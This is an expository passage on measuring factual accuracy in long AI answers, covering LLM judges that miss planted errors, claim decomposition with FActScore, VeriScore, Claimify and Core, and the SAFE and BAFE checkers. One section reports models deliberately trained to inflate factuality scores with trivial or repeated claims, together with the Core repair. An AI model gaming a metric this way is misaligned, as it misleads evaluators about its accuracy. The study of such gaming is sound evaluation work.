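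The judge also needs the right evidence. When Kumar and colleagues supplied a plausible but wrong document, false alarms rose by about two-thirds. A correct but incomplete reference answer can also mislead a judge. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that compared 624 answers with references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references left something out. If a reference on cholera doesn't mention the brewery, for example, a judge could reject a true claim about the brewery.

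### Errors planted in good answers

The most detailed study of missed errors, *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024), started with answers that GPT-4 Turbo had written to about 500 prompts. The same model then made altered copies, each with one type of flaw, such as misspellings, a wrong formula or a false fact. Graduate students compared the copies with the originals and counted an alteration as an error only if they thought it should lower the answer's score.

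There were six kinds of factual errors. The last column of this table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo, now acting as the judge, failed to lower its score when the prompt asked for an explanation and a score.

| Kind of error | Example | Altered answers | Score did not fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar but wrong fact | "electricity" becomes "magnetism" | 94 | 48 |
| Wrong name | "Poland" becomes "London" | 87 | 44 |
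| Added false fact | a new false statement on the same topic | 68 | 38 |
| Wrong number | "1987" becomes "1887" | 74 | 44 |
| Reversed fact | "will have" becomes "won't have" | 91 | 42 |
| Missing fact | an essential fact disappears | 69 | 44 |

The judge therefore missed 59% of the altered numbers (44 of 74) and 54% of all the factual errors. Other leading models of the time did worse with this prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 73% of the factual errors and Claude 3 Opus missed 84%.

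Doddapaneni and colleagues compared eleven prompts. Some named a criterion for the judge to apply, which for factual questions was hallucination (invented content). Some included a rubric describing what each score means, or rules for choosing between two answers. When the judge compared the altered answer with the original, it got credit only if it picked the original both when it came first and when it came second. They also tested harmless rewrites, which should not change the verdict.

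| What the judge had to do | Factual errors missed | Harmless rewrites that changed the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Give a score only | 67% | 17% |
| Explain and score | 54% | 29% |
| Explain and score, with a rubric | 73% | 4% |
| Explain and score on a named criterion | 74% | 4% |
| Explain and score on a named criterion, with a rubric | 76% | 3% |
| Choose between two answers | 52% | 7% |
| Explain and choose | 46% | 26% |
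| Explain and choose, with rules | 63% | 26% |
| Explain and choose on a named criterion | 44% | 29% |
| Explain and choose on a named criterion, with rules | 42% | 28% |
| Explain and score against a correct reference | 11% | 37% |

Among the prompts for scoring one answer without a reference, the plain request to explain and score missed the fewest errors. But with this prompt the judge also changed its score for 29% of the harmless rewrites, so some of its apparent detections were probably noise. With a rubric, the judge lowered its score for only 27% of the factual errors, but it changed its score for just 4% of the harmless rewrites. The gap between the two rates is 23 percentage points with the rubric and 17 without it. This suggests that the rubric made the judge more cautious rather than worse at finding errors, though the comparison is rough because the harmless rewrites came from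 other kinds of tasks as well.

The 11% miss rate for the judge with a reference is not directly comparable with the other rates. An error counted as missed only if the altered answer got a perfect 10, and the judge also gave less than 10 to 37% of the harmless rewrites. The reference was also the original answer, so the judge could find the error by comparing two nearly identical texts, which an evaluator grading a new answer can't do.

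### Errors the judge reports but does not penalize

Sometimes the judge's explanation mentioned an error but the score did not fall. To count these cases, Doddapaneni and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo read the explanations. With the plain explain-and-score prompt, the explanations mentioned only 21 of the 260 factual errors that had not lowered the score, including 3 of the 44 altered numbers, so the judge had apparently failed to detect the rest.

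When the prompt named hallucination as the criterion, the judge's explanations reported 111 of the 356 errors that its scores missed, including 16 of 56 altered numbers. If these count as found, the two prompts missed almost the same share of factual errors, 50% and 51%. Naming the criterion therefore seems to have changed how the judge scored the errors it found, but not how many it found. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo checked the explanations for any reported mistake, so some of the 111 may have been about something other than the planted error.

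A judge may consider an error too small to matter, or the scale may be too coarse to show it. Two of the rubric prompts allowed only scores from 1 to 3, and widening the range to 5 helped slightly. Even a ten-point scale can hide an error in a long answer. In the cholera answer, 36 of 40 claims (90%) are true, and correcting the death toll raises that to 37 (92.5%). A judge that calculated these shares correctly and rounded them to a whole number out of ten would give both versions a 9.

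Scores do fall when many details are wrong. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) altered 100 correct answers in four steps, until only about a fifth of the facts remained. Six judges' scores correlated with the level of damage at −0.62 to −0.74, compared with −0.87 for the best grader that checks claims one by one. The judges were fairly small open-weight models, though they had a correct reference. A single score is therefore better at separating a good answer from a very bad one than at revealing one wrong date.

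### Tests of newer judges

Later models still miss most planted errors when they score a long text as a whole. For *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) made 200 pairs of research reports, each consisting of an AI-written original and a copy with one passage altered. Each model scored the two versions separately and succeeded if it gave the original the higher score. GPT-5.3-Codex did best, succeeding on 47.5% of pairs. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 38.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 on 35.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 32.5%.

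Many of the planted flaws were irrelevant or badly written passages rather than factual errors. The four judges scored between 30% and 52% on faithfulness to the evidence, the category closest to factual accuracy. A tie counted as a failure, so some judges may have noticed a flaw without changing the score. Stronger models have come out since this test in May 2026 and may do better.

Judges do much better when they compare two short texts that differ in one error. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on pairs of explanations, each three to five sentences long, where one explanation in each pair had a planted error. Most judges chose correctly over 90% of the time on most measures. On 139 pairs designed to be harder, the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 76% of the time overall and 81% of the time when the error was factual. GPT-4o was right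 42% of the time on the factual errors, which is worse than guessing.

Two real answers to a question usually differ in dozens of claims, which makes it harder to choose the better one. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,323 comparisons between long answers of similar quality, in English and Chinese. For each pair, people with relevant training compared both answers with an expert-approved reference, then chose the better one or declared a tie. The model judges got the same reference. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 62.5% of the time, compared with 79.9% for three other people, all with doctorates, and 47.7% for a rule based on length alone.

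Judges rarely declared a tie. GPT-4o did best of the seven models tested on ties, but it recognized only 9% of them in English and 15% in Chinese. Fan and colleagues examined the mistakes of two judges and found that most were failures to identify the key points or to penalize irrelevant or false details. The 62.5% figure shows that even a judge with a good reference often picks a different answer than trained people do. It doesn't measure how often judges detect errors, because the benchmark rewards complete answers as well as accurate ones.

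A judge can also mark the words that are wrong. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, using articles from Nikkei, the Japanese newspaper publisher where they worked. They studied 234 published corrections to learn what journalists get wrong, then planted similar errors in 1,100 articles by replacing names, dates, figures, units and other words. They replaced every occurrence of each chosen word so that the article stayed consistent, and left another 100 articles unchanged.

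GPT-5.4, given six worked examples but no access to outside sources, found 38.8% of the wrong words, and 78.7% of the words it marked were wrong. The F1 score, the usual way to combine these rates, is 2PR/(P + R), where R is the first rate and P is the second. Here it was 52.0%. On 147 errors that the newspaper had actually printed and later corrected, F1 was only 16.9%. These errors may have been harder partly because the newspaper's staff had already missed them.

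The model did best on errors that conflicted with the surrounding text and much worse on those that took outside knowledge to detect. It was also relatively good at spotting wrong units and misplaced zeros, which often produce absurd values. If that pattern holds, it would be more likely to catch a cholera death toll of 616,000 than one of 1,200.

GPT-5's much higher detection rate of 71–80% on the medical answers is not directly comparable with these results. GPT-5 judged those answers one section at a time, and the calculation left out almost all errors that neither it nor the human readers flagged. The Nikkei test included every planted error, however hard it was to find.

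### Which human weaknesses model judges share

Model judges can favor long answers, as human raters do. AlpacaEval's GPT-4 Turbo judge, for example, picked one model's answers far more often when the prompt asked for detail than when it asked for concision. Li, Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of length by padding the wrong answer in each pair with irrelevant text until it was about twice as long. In a separate version, they rewrote the answers in a polished, formal style. They counted a judge as correct only if it also got the plain pair right, and reported results for 245 pairs that at least one judge got wrong.

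| Judge | Right on plain and polished pairs | Right on plain and padded pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74% | 32% |

Padding badly misled Llama 3.3, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did equally well in both conditions. Length bias therefore varies greatly between judges, and evaluators should measure it in the judge they plan to use. The polished versions test formal style more than confidence, so they are only indirect evidence about assertive wording.

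*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) reports that judges often gave research reports credit for dense tables and figures without checking whether the data were correct or traceable. Of the judges' mistakes the paper analyzed, 7.7% came from treating length, organization or formatting as a sign of quality. Another 7.7% came from gaps in the judges' own knowledge, which led them to reject true facts as invented.

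The order of two answers can also affect the model's verdict. When GPT-4 Turbo had to explain and choose in the 2024 study, its verdict was inconsistent between the two orders for 172 of the 483 factual errors. Running each comparison in both orders reveals these inconsistencies but doubles the number of runs.

A model judge processes every word of the answer, and it can start its thousandth grading from the same state as its first. Skimming may be one reason people miss errors, but neither skimming nor fatigue can explain a model judge's mistakes.

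Language models still have trouble grading long texts. When Wang and colleagues had judges score individual passages instead of whole reports, using the same rubric, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 38% to 55% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 33% to 57%. Part of the gain may come from the scoring, since a flaw affects a passage's score more than a whole report's. An evaluator can get this benefit by splitting an answer into sections, but this would do little to help a tired human rater.

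### When to ask for a list of errors

A list of errors is more useful than a score when an answer is mostly right and the evaluator needs to know what is wrong with it. A judge with GPT-5.4's detection rate on the Nikkei articles would find one or two of the four errors in the cholera answer. The evaluator could then check those claims, whereas a score of 9 would not show where to look.

The advantage shrinks when errors are rare, because false alarms take up more of the list. Suppose 1% of claims are false, and a judge finds 39% of them but also flags 1% of the true claims. Across 100 answers of 40 claims each, it would correctly flag about 16 errors and wrongly flag about 40 true claims. This problem didn't arise in the Nikkei test because more than nine in ten articles contained an error. Someone therefore needs to check the claims flagged by a judge without evidence. Kumar and colleagues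 cut false alarms by 14% when they numbered the sentences of the source and required the judge to cite one for each complaint.

Grading the whole answer works better for finding faults that no single passage reveals. Wang and colleagues found that judges were better at noticing that a report had drifted off topic when they read all of it. A score may also be enough to rank answers whose quality differs widely. However, *DeepResearch RewardBench* found that scoring each research report separately often produced ties or the wrong order, even when the differences were clear.

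An evaluator who needs a number can still have the judge identify errors, then use a fixed rule to turn them into a score. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* tested a simple version, in which the judge only picks an error category and a table converts it into a score. Across 48 comparisons, one model's systematic errors worked against the human graders' result 29 times when it scored answers on a five-point scale and 4 times when it picked a category. For a second model, the figures were 21 and 4.

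## Splitting an answer into claims

A judge can give the cholera answer 9 out of 10 without considering whether Pasteur isolated the bacterium. *Decomposition*, splitting an answer into separate claims before checking them, requires a checker to accept or reject that claim individually. The split also affects the score before any checking begins, because it determines how many claims there are to count.

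### From three sentences to five claims

Suppose the invented answer ends like this:

> Snow, a London physician, died of a stroke in 1858. In the 1880s the brilliant Louis Pasteur isolated the bacterium that causes cholera. It spreads through contaminated water, as he had argued, and his story should inspire us all.

Most methods have a language model do the splitting, in roughly these steps:

1. *Split the text into sentences.* The model handles one sentence at a time, but it also sees the neighbouring ones.
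2. *Extract the claims.* The first sentence contains three: Snow was a London physician, he died in 1858, and he died of a stroke.
3. *Make each claim understandable alone.* In the third sentence, "it" becomes "cholera" and "he" becomes "John Snow".
4. *Drop what nobody can check.* This removes "brilliant" and the remark about inspiration.
5. *Remove duplicates.* Earlier in the answer, the reader has already learned that Snow was a London physician and that he blamed contaminated water.

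Five claims remain, the last of the answer's 40:

- Claim 36: John Snow died in 1858.
- Claim 37: John Snow died of a stroke.
- Claim 38: Louis Pasteur isolated the cholera bacterium in the 1880s.
- Claim 39: A bacterium causes cholera.
- Claim 40: Cholera spreads through contaminated water.

Splitting the passage into a list separates the false attribution from the true statements about Snow and cholera around it, so a checker can compare that claim with an encyclopedia.

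The order of the steps varies. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) compared the output of several set-ups against lists of claims written by people. The best set-up made the text self-contained, then split it sentence by sentence, and scored 81.8 out of 100. The score measures shared wording, so a correct claim phrased differently loses marks.

### FActScore

Most later methods build on FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in their 2023 study of biographies written by three AI systems. The 183 subjects ranged widely in nationality, profession and fame. InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, drafted a list of the claims in each biography, and annotators revised it. Other annotators then either marked each claim as irrelevant or checked it against Wikipedia and labelled it supported or not supported. When two annotators labelled the same biography,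 they agreed 88–96% of the time, depending on the system.

| System | Requests it declined | Factual precision | Precision without irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 0.5% | 42.5% | 49% |
| ChatGPT | 14.2% | 58.3% | 65% |
| PerplexityAI (with web search) | 9.3% | 71.5% | 85% |

The last column is calculated from the published shares of each label, which imply that irrelevant claims counted against a system. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person. A rule that excluded those claims would have raised its score by almost 14 points, which is about the size of the gap between ChatGPT and PerplexityAI.

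ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and all three systems did worse on later claims. Min and colleagues suggested that this was partly because basic facts such as nationality come early and appear often in training data.

PerplexityAI could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page, so Min and colleagues examined 30 of its unsupported claims. In 13 cases, a single sentence on Wikipedia contradicted the claim, usually on a name, number or date. For example, PerplexityAI dated Glover Teixeira's American citizenship to November 2023 instead of November 2020. Checking another seven required reading the whole page, often to confirm that it didn't mention something. Five were subjective statements, such as praise copied from a journalist, and three were annotators' mistakes. Citations were no guide to accuracy, since 36.0% of supported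 sentences and 37.6% of unsupported sentences had one.

Min and colleagues also automated the method and applied it to 6,500 biographies written by twelve models and by people. Every model scored well below the human writers, but these scores are out of date because newer models make far fewer errors in biographies.

### What counts as checkable

FActScore lists everything in a text as a claim. This works well enough for biographies, which consist mostly of plain facts, but answers to other questions also contain advice, examples and opinions. SAFE, a 2024 method that reuses FActScore's splitting instructions, extracted "My grandpa assembled a TV" as a claim. The answer loses marks because no search can confirm this.

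*VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) proposed a narrower rule: a claim describes a single event or state, with the details, such as time and place, that a reader needs to identify it. The rule excludes advice, fiction and opinion. Under this rule, GPT-4's biographies contained about two claims per sentence and its short stories almost none (0.03). Three raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of their judgments. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still used VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main measure of factuality.

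A strict rule can also discard claims that should stay. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) measured this in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, which introduced Claimify, a method developed at Microsoft. Claimify first checks whether a sentence contains anything verifiable. If only part of the sentence is verifiable, it rewrites the sentence to keep that part. Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with VeriScore, SAFE and DnD on 396 long answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, using GPT-4o for all four methods.

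| Method | Claims extracted | Claims faithful to the answer | Checkable details captured | Uncheckable details left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

Few of VeriScore's claims failed to follow from the answers, but it left out 44% of the checkable details. If it skipped false details as often as true ones, an average of 1.8 of the cholera answer's four errors would never reach the checker. For Claimify, the average would be 0.5. DnD captured the most details, but about 3,000 of its claims did not follow from the answers, and a checker who rejects one of those claims counts the splitter's mistake as an error in the answer.

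GPT-4o also did the grading in this test, and Metropolitansky and Larson were assessing their own method, but they reviewed the grades for 80 sentences by hand and agreed with 97% of the labels for captured details. Grading mistakes at that rate can't explain the difference between 56% and 88%. VeriScore's omissions are the more serious fault for someone looking for errors, who can skip an opinion on the list but can't check a claim that was left out.

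### How claim size changes the score

Another part of the cholera answer might produce these four claims:

- The outbreak began in Soho, in London, in August 1849.
- The physician John Snow traced the outbreak to a pump on Broad Street.
- The parish removed the pump's handle on 8 September at Snow's request.
- Henry Whitehead, a local clergyman, interviewed residents about the outbreak.

Only the year is wrong, but it makes the whole first claim false, so precision is 3 out of 4, or 75%. A finer splitter would divide each claim into three. The first would become "The outbreak was in London", "The outbreak was in Soho" and "The outbreak began in August 1849". Precision would then be 11 out of 12, or 92%, even though the text and its one error haven't changed.

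More generally, suppose each coarse claim contains m details and each detail has an independent probability q of being wrong. Fine claims have a precision of 1 − q, and coarse claims (1 − q)^m. With q at 5% and three details per claim, precision is 95% for fine claims and 86% for coarse ones. The gap shrinks when errors fall in the same coarse claim. If Whitehead had never existed, all three details about him would be false, and that error alone would produce a score of 75% for both fine and coarse claims.

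Scores from different splitters are not comparable, even when the checking is identical. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) showed this by changing only the splitter on biographies of 500 people written by twelve models. The average number of claims per biography that matched the original text varied with the splitter from 20.0 to 42.3, and the FActScores changed too.

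Wanner and colleagues favour the splitter that produced 42.3. It follows the philosopher Bertrand Russell's idea of atomic facts and divides a sentence until each claim gives one property of a thing or one relation between two things. Metropolitansky and Larson object that splitting has no natural stopping point. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" becomes two claims, but someone could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". They left fineness out of their criteria for a good claim, partly because earlier studies had found that finer splitting doesn't consistently make checking more accurate.

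With coarse claims, the risk is instead that a checker accepts the whole claim after finding evidence for only some of its parts, which *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports sometimes happens. A checker who finds a page confirming that the outbreak began in Soho in August might pass the first claim without noticing the year, and the score would be 100%.

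The best claim size also depends on who or what does the checking. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes two systems that train a splitter to suit a particular model checker. One of them improved the checker's F1 score by up to 6.24 points. This helps in a fixed automatic pipeline, but it doesn't provide a general rule about size for human checkers.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) avoids choosing between the two sizes by storing a claim as a core statement with separate qualifiers. The first cholera claim would have the core "the outbreak began in Soho", with "London" and "August 1849" as qualifiers. The checker is given the whole claim and marks the part that is wrong. The core and the qualifiers each count as one unit, so the wrong year makes one of the three units wrong.

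TriQua was tested on 157 of the ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore study. With the main model used in the tests, its scores differed from the human ones by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore. This gain is small, and the human scores counted fine claims, which favours any method that counts small units. TriQua also marks the wrong detail, which is more useful because an evaluator can see, for example, that the problem is the year and not the place.

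### Claims that go missing or change meaning

Models are now good at splitting simple text into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misrepresented the answer, and 13 others were accurate but could not be understood without the surrounding text.

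Answers that argue or explain are harder to split. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFACT*, had four people examine 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from answers to real users' prompts. They found that 12.7% were incomplete, and about half of these had lost a condition. One answer, for example, warned that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewelry disappeared. SAFE extracted the predicted fall without the condition, so the checker would be judging a forecast that the answer never made. SAFE also missed an average of 1.24 claims per answer, counting only those about how events were related in time or by cause.

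VERIFACT repairs the list of claims with a second pass. A program finds stretches of the answer that no claim covers, and three models check whether anything important is missing or incomplete. If any of the three flags a problem, a model rewrites the claim or adds a new one. Together, the three models caught 85% of the missing claims and 89% of the incomplete ones that people had identified, and the repair cut the number of missing claims by 37%. An evaluator can do something similar by hand by crossing out each phrase that the list covers and reading what is left.

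Recent models still have this problem. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (November 2026), a study of promises in companies' stock-market filings, lists omitted, incomplete and merged claims among its failures. When two promises end up in one claim, a single verdict can hide that the company kept only one.

A split claim can also fail to identify the right person. FActScore left pronouns as they were, so one of its claims reads "His notable film credits include The Game." A splitter that replaces pronouns with names may choose the wrong name. In the cholera passage, "he" comes soon after Pasteur's name, and a careless splitter would produce "Louis Pasteur had argued that cholera spreads through contaminated water". The checker would then look for evidence about the wrong scientist.

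A checker can also make the opposite mistake and accept a claim on evidence about someone else. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a text that describes Miller, an adviser to President Trump, as the architect of an immigration policy. If the splitter reduces this to "Miller has been described as an architect", a search may find a Miller who designs buildings, and the checker will label the claim supported.

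One study measured how much lost context matters by having a model rewrite each claim with as much context as possible, then searching for evidence on both versions. Using Google, the two versions got different verdicts for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and 13.0% of DnD's, with the other two methods in between. Some of these differences may come from the searches returning different pages rather than from the missing context, but the results still suggest that none of the four methods has solved the problem.

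When a sentence is ambiguous, Claimify checks whether a group of readers would probably agree on its meaning. If so, it clarifies the sentence and puts any inferred words in brackets. Otherwise it sets the whole sentence aside. This prevents false accusations, but any error in that sentence goes unchecked unless a person reads it. In *The Warrant Gap* (2026), a model instead rechecks each small piece alongside the full original statement.

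### True claims that form a false account

The most serious error in the cholera answer is the statement that deaths began to fall because the parish removed the pump handle. A fine-grained splitter may turn this into "Deaths began to fall" and "The parish removed the pump handle". Both claims are true, but the split has dropped the word "because", which made the original statement false.

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) examines a version of this problem involving people who share a name. In one biography, a model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the year of death to an American football coach. Each claim is true of some Dick Hanley, so the biography's FActScore was 100%, even though it described no real person.

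Researchers gave models Wikipedia passages about 500 names, each shared by 4.6 people on average, and asked for biographies. Annotators scored 100 texts from each of three models, first in the usual way and then with D-FActScore. D-FActScore groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, finds the best-matching Wikipedia page, and checks every claim in the group against that page alone.

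| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |

The correction reversed the ranking of Llama and Tulu, because Llama copied sentences from the passages more faithfully but was worse at keeping the people apart. The models are old and the names were chosen to be difficult, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current answers on well-known subjects. A human checker can easily make the same correction by establishing who the answer is about before checking any claim, then rejecting evidence about anyone else.

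Grouping by person doesn't help with false causes. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain, and they leave such cases to future work. Liu, Zhang and colleagues partly address the problem in VERIFACT by adding a second pass that restores missing claims about time and cause. For the cholera answer, this pass should add "The removal of the handle caused deaths to fall", which a checker can reject.

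A writer can also imply a false cause without using "because", by changing the order of events. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A model broke each summary into events, shuffled them, and wrote a smooth new text that presented them as happening in the wrong order. In one story, Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. In the altered version, Amy goes out with John first, and this seems to provoke Mike's violence.

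FActScore, using GPT-4o mini, scored an accurate summary above a shuffled one 50.5% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The same model did so 64.2% of the time when it judged the whole text at once. This is one of the few tasks where splitting an answer into claims made errors harder to find.

Their repair, DoveScore, separates claims about events from descriptions such as "Octopuses have three hearts". It checks both kinds, then compares the order of the true events in the text with their order in the source, and lowers the score for each reversed pair. It reached 65.3%, far better than FActScore but only one point above the whole-text judge. All these results come from one small model and artificial texts, and newer models may do better. For now, the evidence supports reading the whole answer once to check the story it tells, as well as checking the list of claims.

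### Scores raised by trivial or repeated claims

A model can raise its factual precision by stating the obvious or repeating itself. The cholera answer scores 90% because 36 of its 40 claims are true. Adding ten claims like "London is a city" would raise the score to 92%, or 46 out of 50, but leave the same four errors.

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to write biographies that were full of trivial statements or repeated one easy fact in many wordings. They scored the biographies with FActScore, with and without their repair, Core.

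| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a correct biography, outscored the normal Mistral by 28 points when it used trivial statements. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, probably because a model needs to know at least one fact about a person before it can repeat one.

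Core runs after an answer is split into claims and before the claims are checked. It gives each claim a weight of −log P, where P is the estimated probability that the claim is true given only statements that hold for anyone, such as "this is a person". A claim with a probability of 99% gets a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 5% gets a weight of 3. Core then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another. It also leaves out claims that follow from those statements alone. Only the selected claims count towards the score.

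Core also prevents a model from earning credit by hedging with every possible answer. If a model writes that a coin landed both heads and tails, a fine splitter produces one true claim and one false one, for a score of 50%. Core keeps the combined claim, which is false, so the score is zero.

Splitters create trivial and repeated claims even when nobody is trying to game the score. Song and colleagues found that SAFE had turned one statement about a museum on Saint Helena into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place." In an example from Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, TriQua split a sentence about two trophies that the footballer Ronaldo won with Corinthians. It attached the club to each trophy, producing four units from three pieces of information, and a final step then removed the repeat. When a repeated claim is false, the duplication lowers the score instead, because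 one error counts several times.

Core takes more work than removing duplicates, and it depends on other models to judge which claims are obvious and which imply one another. It lowered Mistral's score by only four points on normal biographies, but by twelve points on medical answers, from 83.4% to 71.3%. An evaluator who isn't worried about deliberate padding can remove duplicates and report the number of distinct claims next to the percentage. The count distinguishes a biography with six claims from one with sixty when both have 80% precision.

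## Checking each claim and computing a score

Once the cholera answer is split into 40 claims, a checker still has to decide which are true. The checker can verify the claim about Pasteur with one look in an encyclopedia. For other claims, no page gives a clear answer, or several pages contradict each other. How a checker handles those cases can change the final score by 20 percentage points or more.

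### From sources to a verdict

Most checkers search for their own evidence instead of relying on the sources an answer cites. Huang and colleagues object that comparing each claim with its cited source skips every claim without a citation, and that a cited paper may itself be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

That evidence may conflict, so the correction system that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues built weighs it using probabilities. Each claim starts at 0.5, and each passage that the search finds gets its own starting probability, such as 0.99 if it comes from a reliable source and less if it doesn't. A model estimates whether the passages support or contradict the claim and one another, and the system combines these estimates into a new probability for the claim. It labels the claim true if the new probability is above 0.5 and false if it is below. If the search finds nothing relevant,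 the claim stays at 0.5 and the system labels it unverified.

Other checkers have a third label. The o3 grader that OpenAI used for its GPT-5 tests could mark a claim "unsure", and the checker in *FactBench* (2024), a benchmark built from real users' prompts, can mark one undecidable. But when researchers compute a score, they often count these claims as wrong.

*LLMPEDIA* (2026) shows how much a score can depend on how evaluators treat unverifiable claims. It checked 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects in an encyclopedia that language models wrote from what they had learned in training. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims confirmed as true fell from 94% to 56%, while the share shown to be false stayed under 2%. The rest were unverifiable. The score falls by 38 points if unverifiable claims count as wrong, but by only about one point, from roughly 98% to 97%, if they are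 left out.

Neither score measures the share of claims that are true. For the most obscure subjects, that share could be anywhere from 56% to more than 98%. *LLMPEDIA* attributes the pattern to a lack of outside evidence, not a rise in falsehoods. That may be right, but false claims about obscure subjects are also harder to refute, so a low false rate is weak evidence of accuracy there. An evaluator can avoid the problem by reporting how many claims were supported, how many were contradicted and how many were left open.

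### One page, a web search, or both

FActScore checks claims against a single Wikipedia page, which takes little effort but can miss facts recorded elsewhere, including on other Wikipedia pages. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the page on the actor Lanny Flaherty doesn't confirm that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, but the page on the film does.

SAFE uses Google instead and runs five searches for each claim. BAFE, the checker from Zhao and colleagues' study of answer length, first checks each claim against the Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support the claim, BAFE runs one Google search and reads the titles and snippets of the top five results.

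To compare the three, Zhao and colleagues had three students, who could use anything on the internet, label 786 claims from 18 biographies. They took the majority's verdict as correct. The biographies averaged 44 claims, about as many as the cholera answer contained.

| Checker | Evidence | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 70% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
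| SAFE | Five Google searches per claim | 84% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | A Wikipedia page, then one Google search if needed | 89% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

Even the most expensive of these costs less than a dollar, while having one person annotate the cholera answer would cost $100 at the rates Niwa and colleagues paid.

BAFE's first stage works much like FActScore, so the two should differ mainly on claims that only the Google search confirms. If so, the 19-point gap in agreement means that at least 150 of the 786 claims were true but not confirmed by the Wikipedia page. A score based on that page alone would be about 19 points too low. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found almost the same gap in a different set of biographies. When they switched from web search to the subject's Wikipedia article, factual precision fell by about 20 points, and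 the ranking of the models changed.

SAFE did worse than BAFE despite searching more. Its five searches often returned the same results, and a snippet can mislead without the page around it. For example, SAFE rejected the true claim that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. It kept finding a snippet that listed "75 wins & 50 nominations" from all awards, and counted the 50 as Academy Award nominations.

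The comparison suits BAFE in one respect, because BAFE starts with Wikipedia and everyone in these biographies has a page there. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that specialized subjects may need other sources, such as journal articles. BAFE also never searches for evidence against a claim that its first stage has accepted, so it can't correct a false claim accepted at that stage.

### SAFE and LongFact

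Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced LongFact and SAFE in 2024. LongFact is a collection of thousands of questions that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) is a method for scoring the answers.

A language model first rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own and decides whether it is relevant to the question. The model then writes five search queries, one at a time, and reads the top three results for each. Finally, it decides whether the results support the claim. This takes up to 13 requests to a model or search engine per claim, or up to 520 for the cholera answer.

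According to Maginative's *Google DeepMind's New Research Shows LLMs Can Outperform Humans in Fact-Checking*, SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers then re-examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76 of them, VentureBeat reported.

If those 100 cases were typical, SAFE was right and the annotators wrong on about 21% of all claims, and the reverse was true on at most 7%. If both were also right whenever they agreed, SAFE's accuracy would be about 93% and the annotators' at most 79%. The second assumption is generous, since a person and a model can easily accept the same plausible falsehood.

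Wei and colleagues described SAFE's performance as superhuman. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowdworker, and compared the description to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. A comparison with professional fact-checkers would have tested the claim more fairly.

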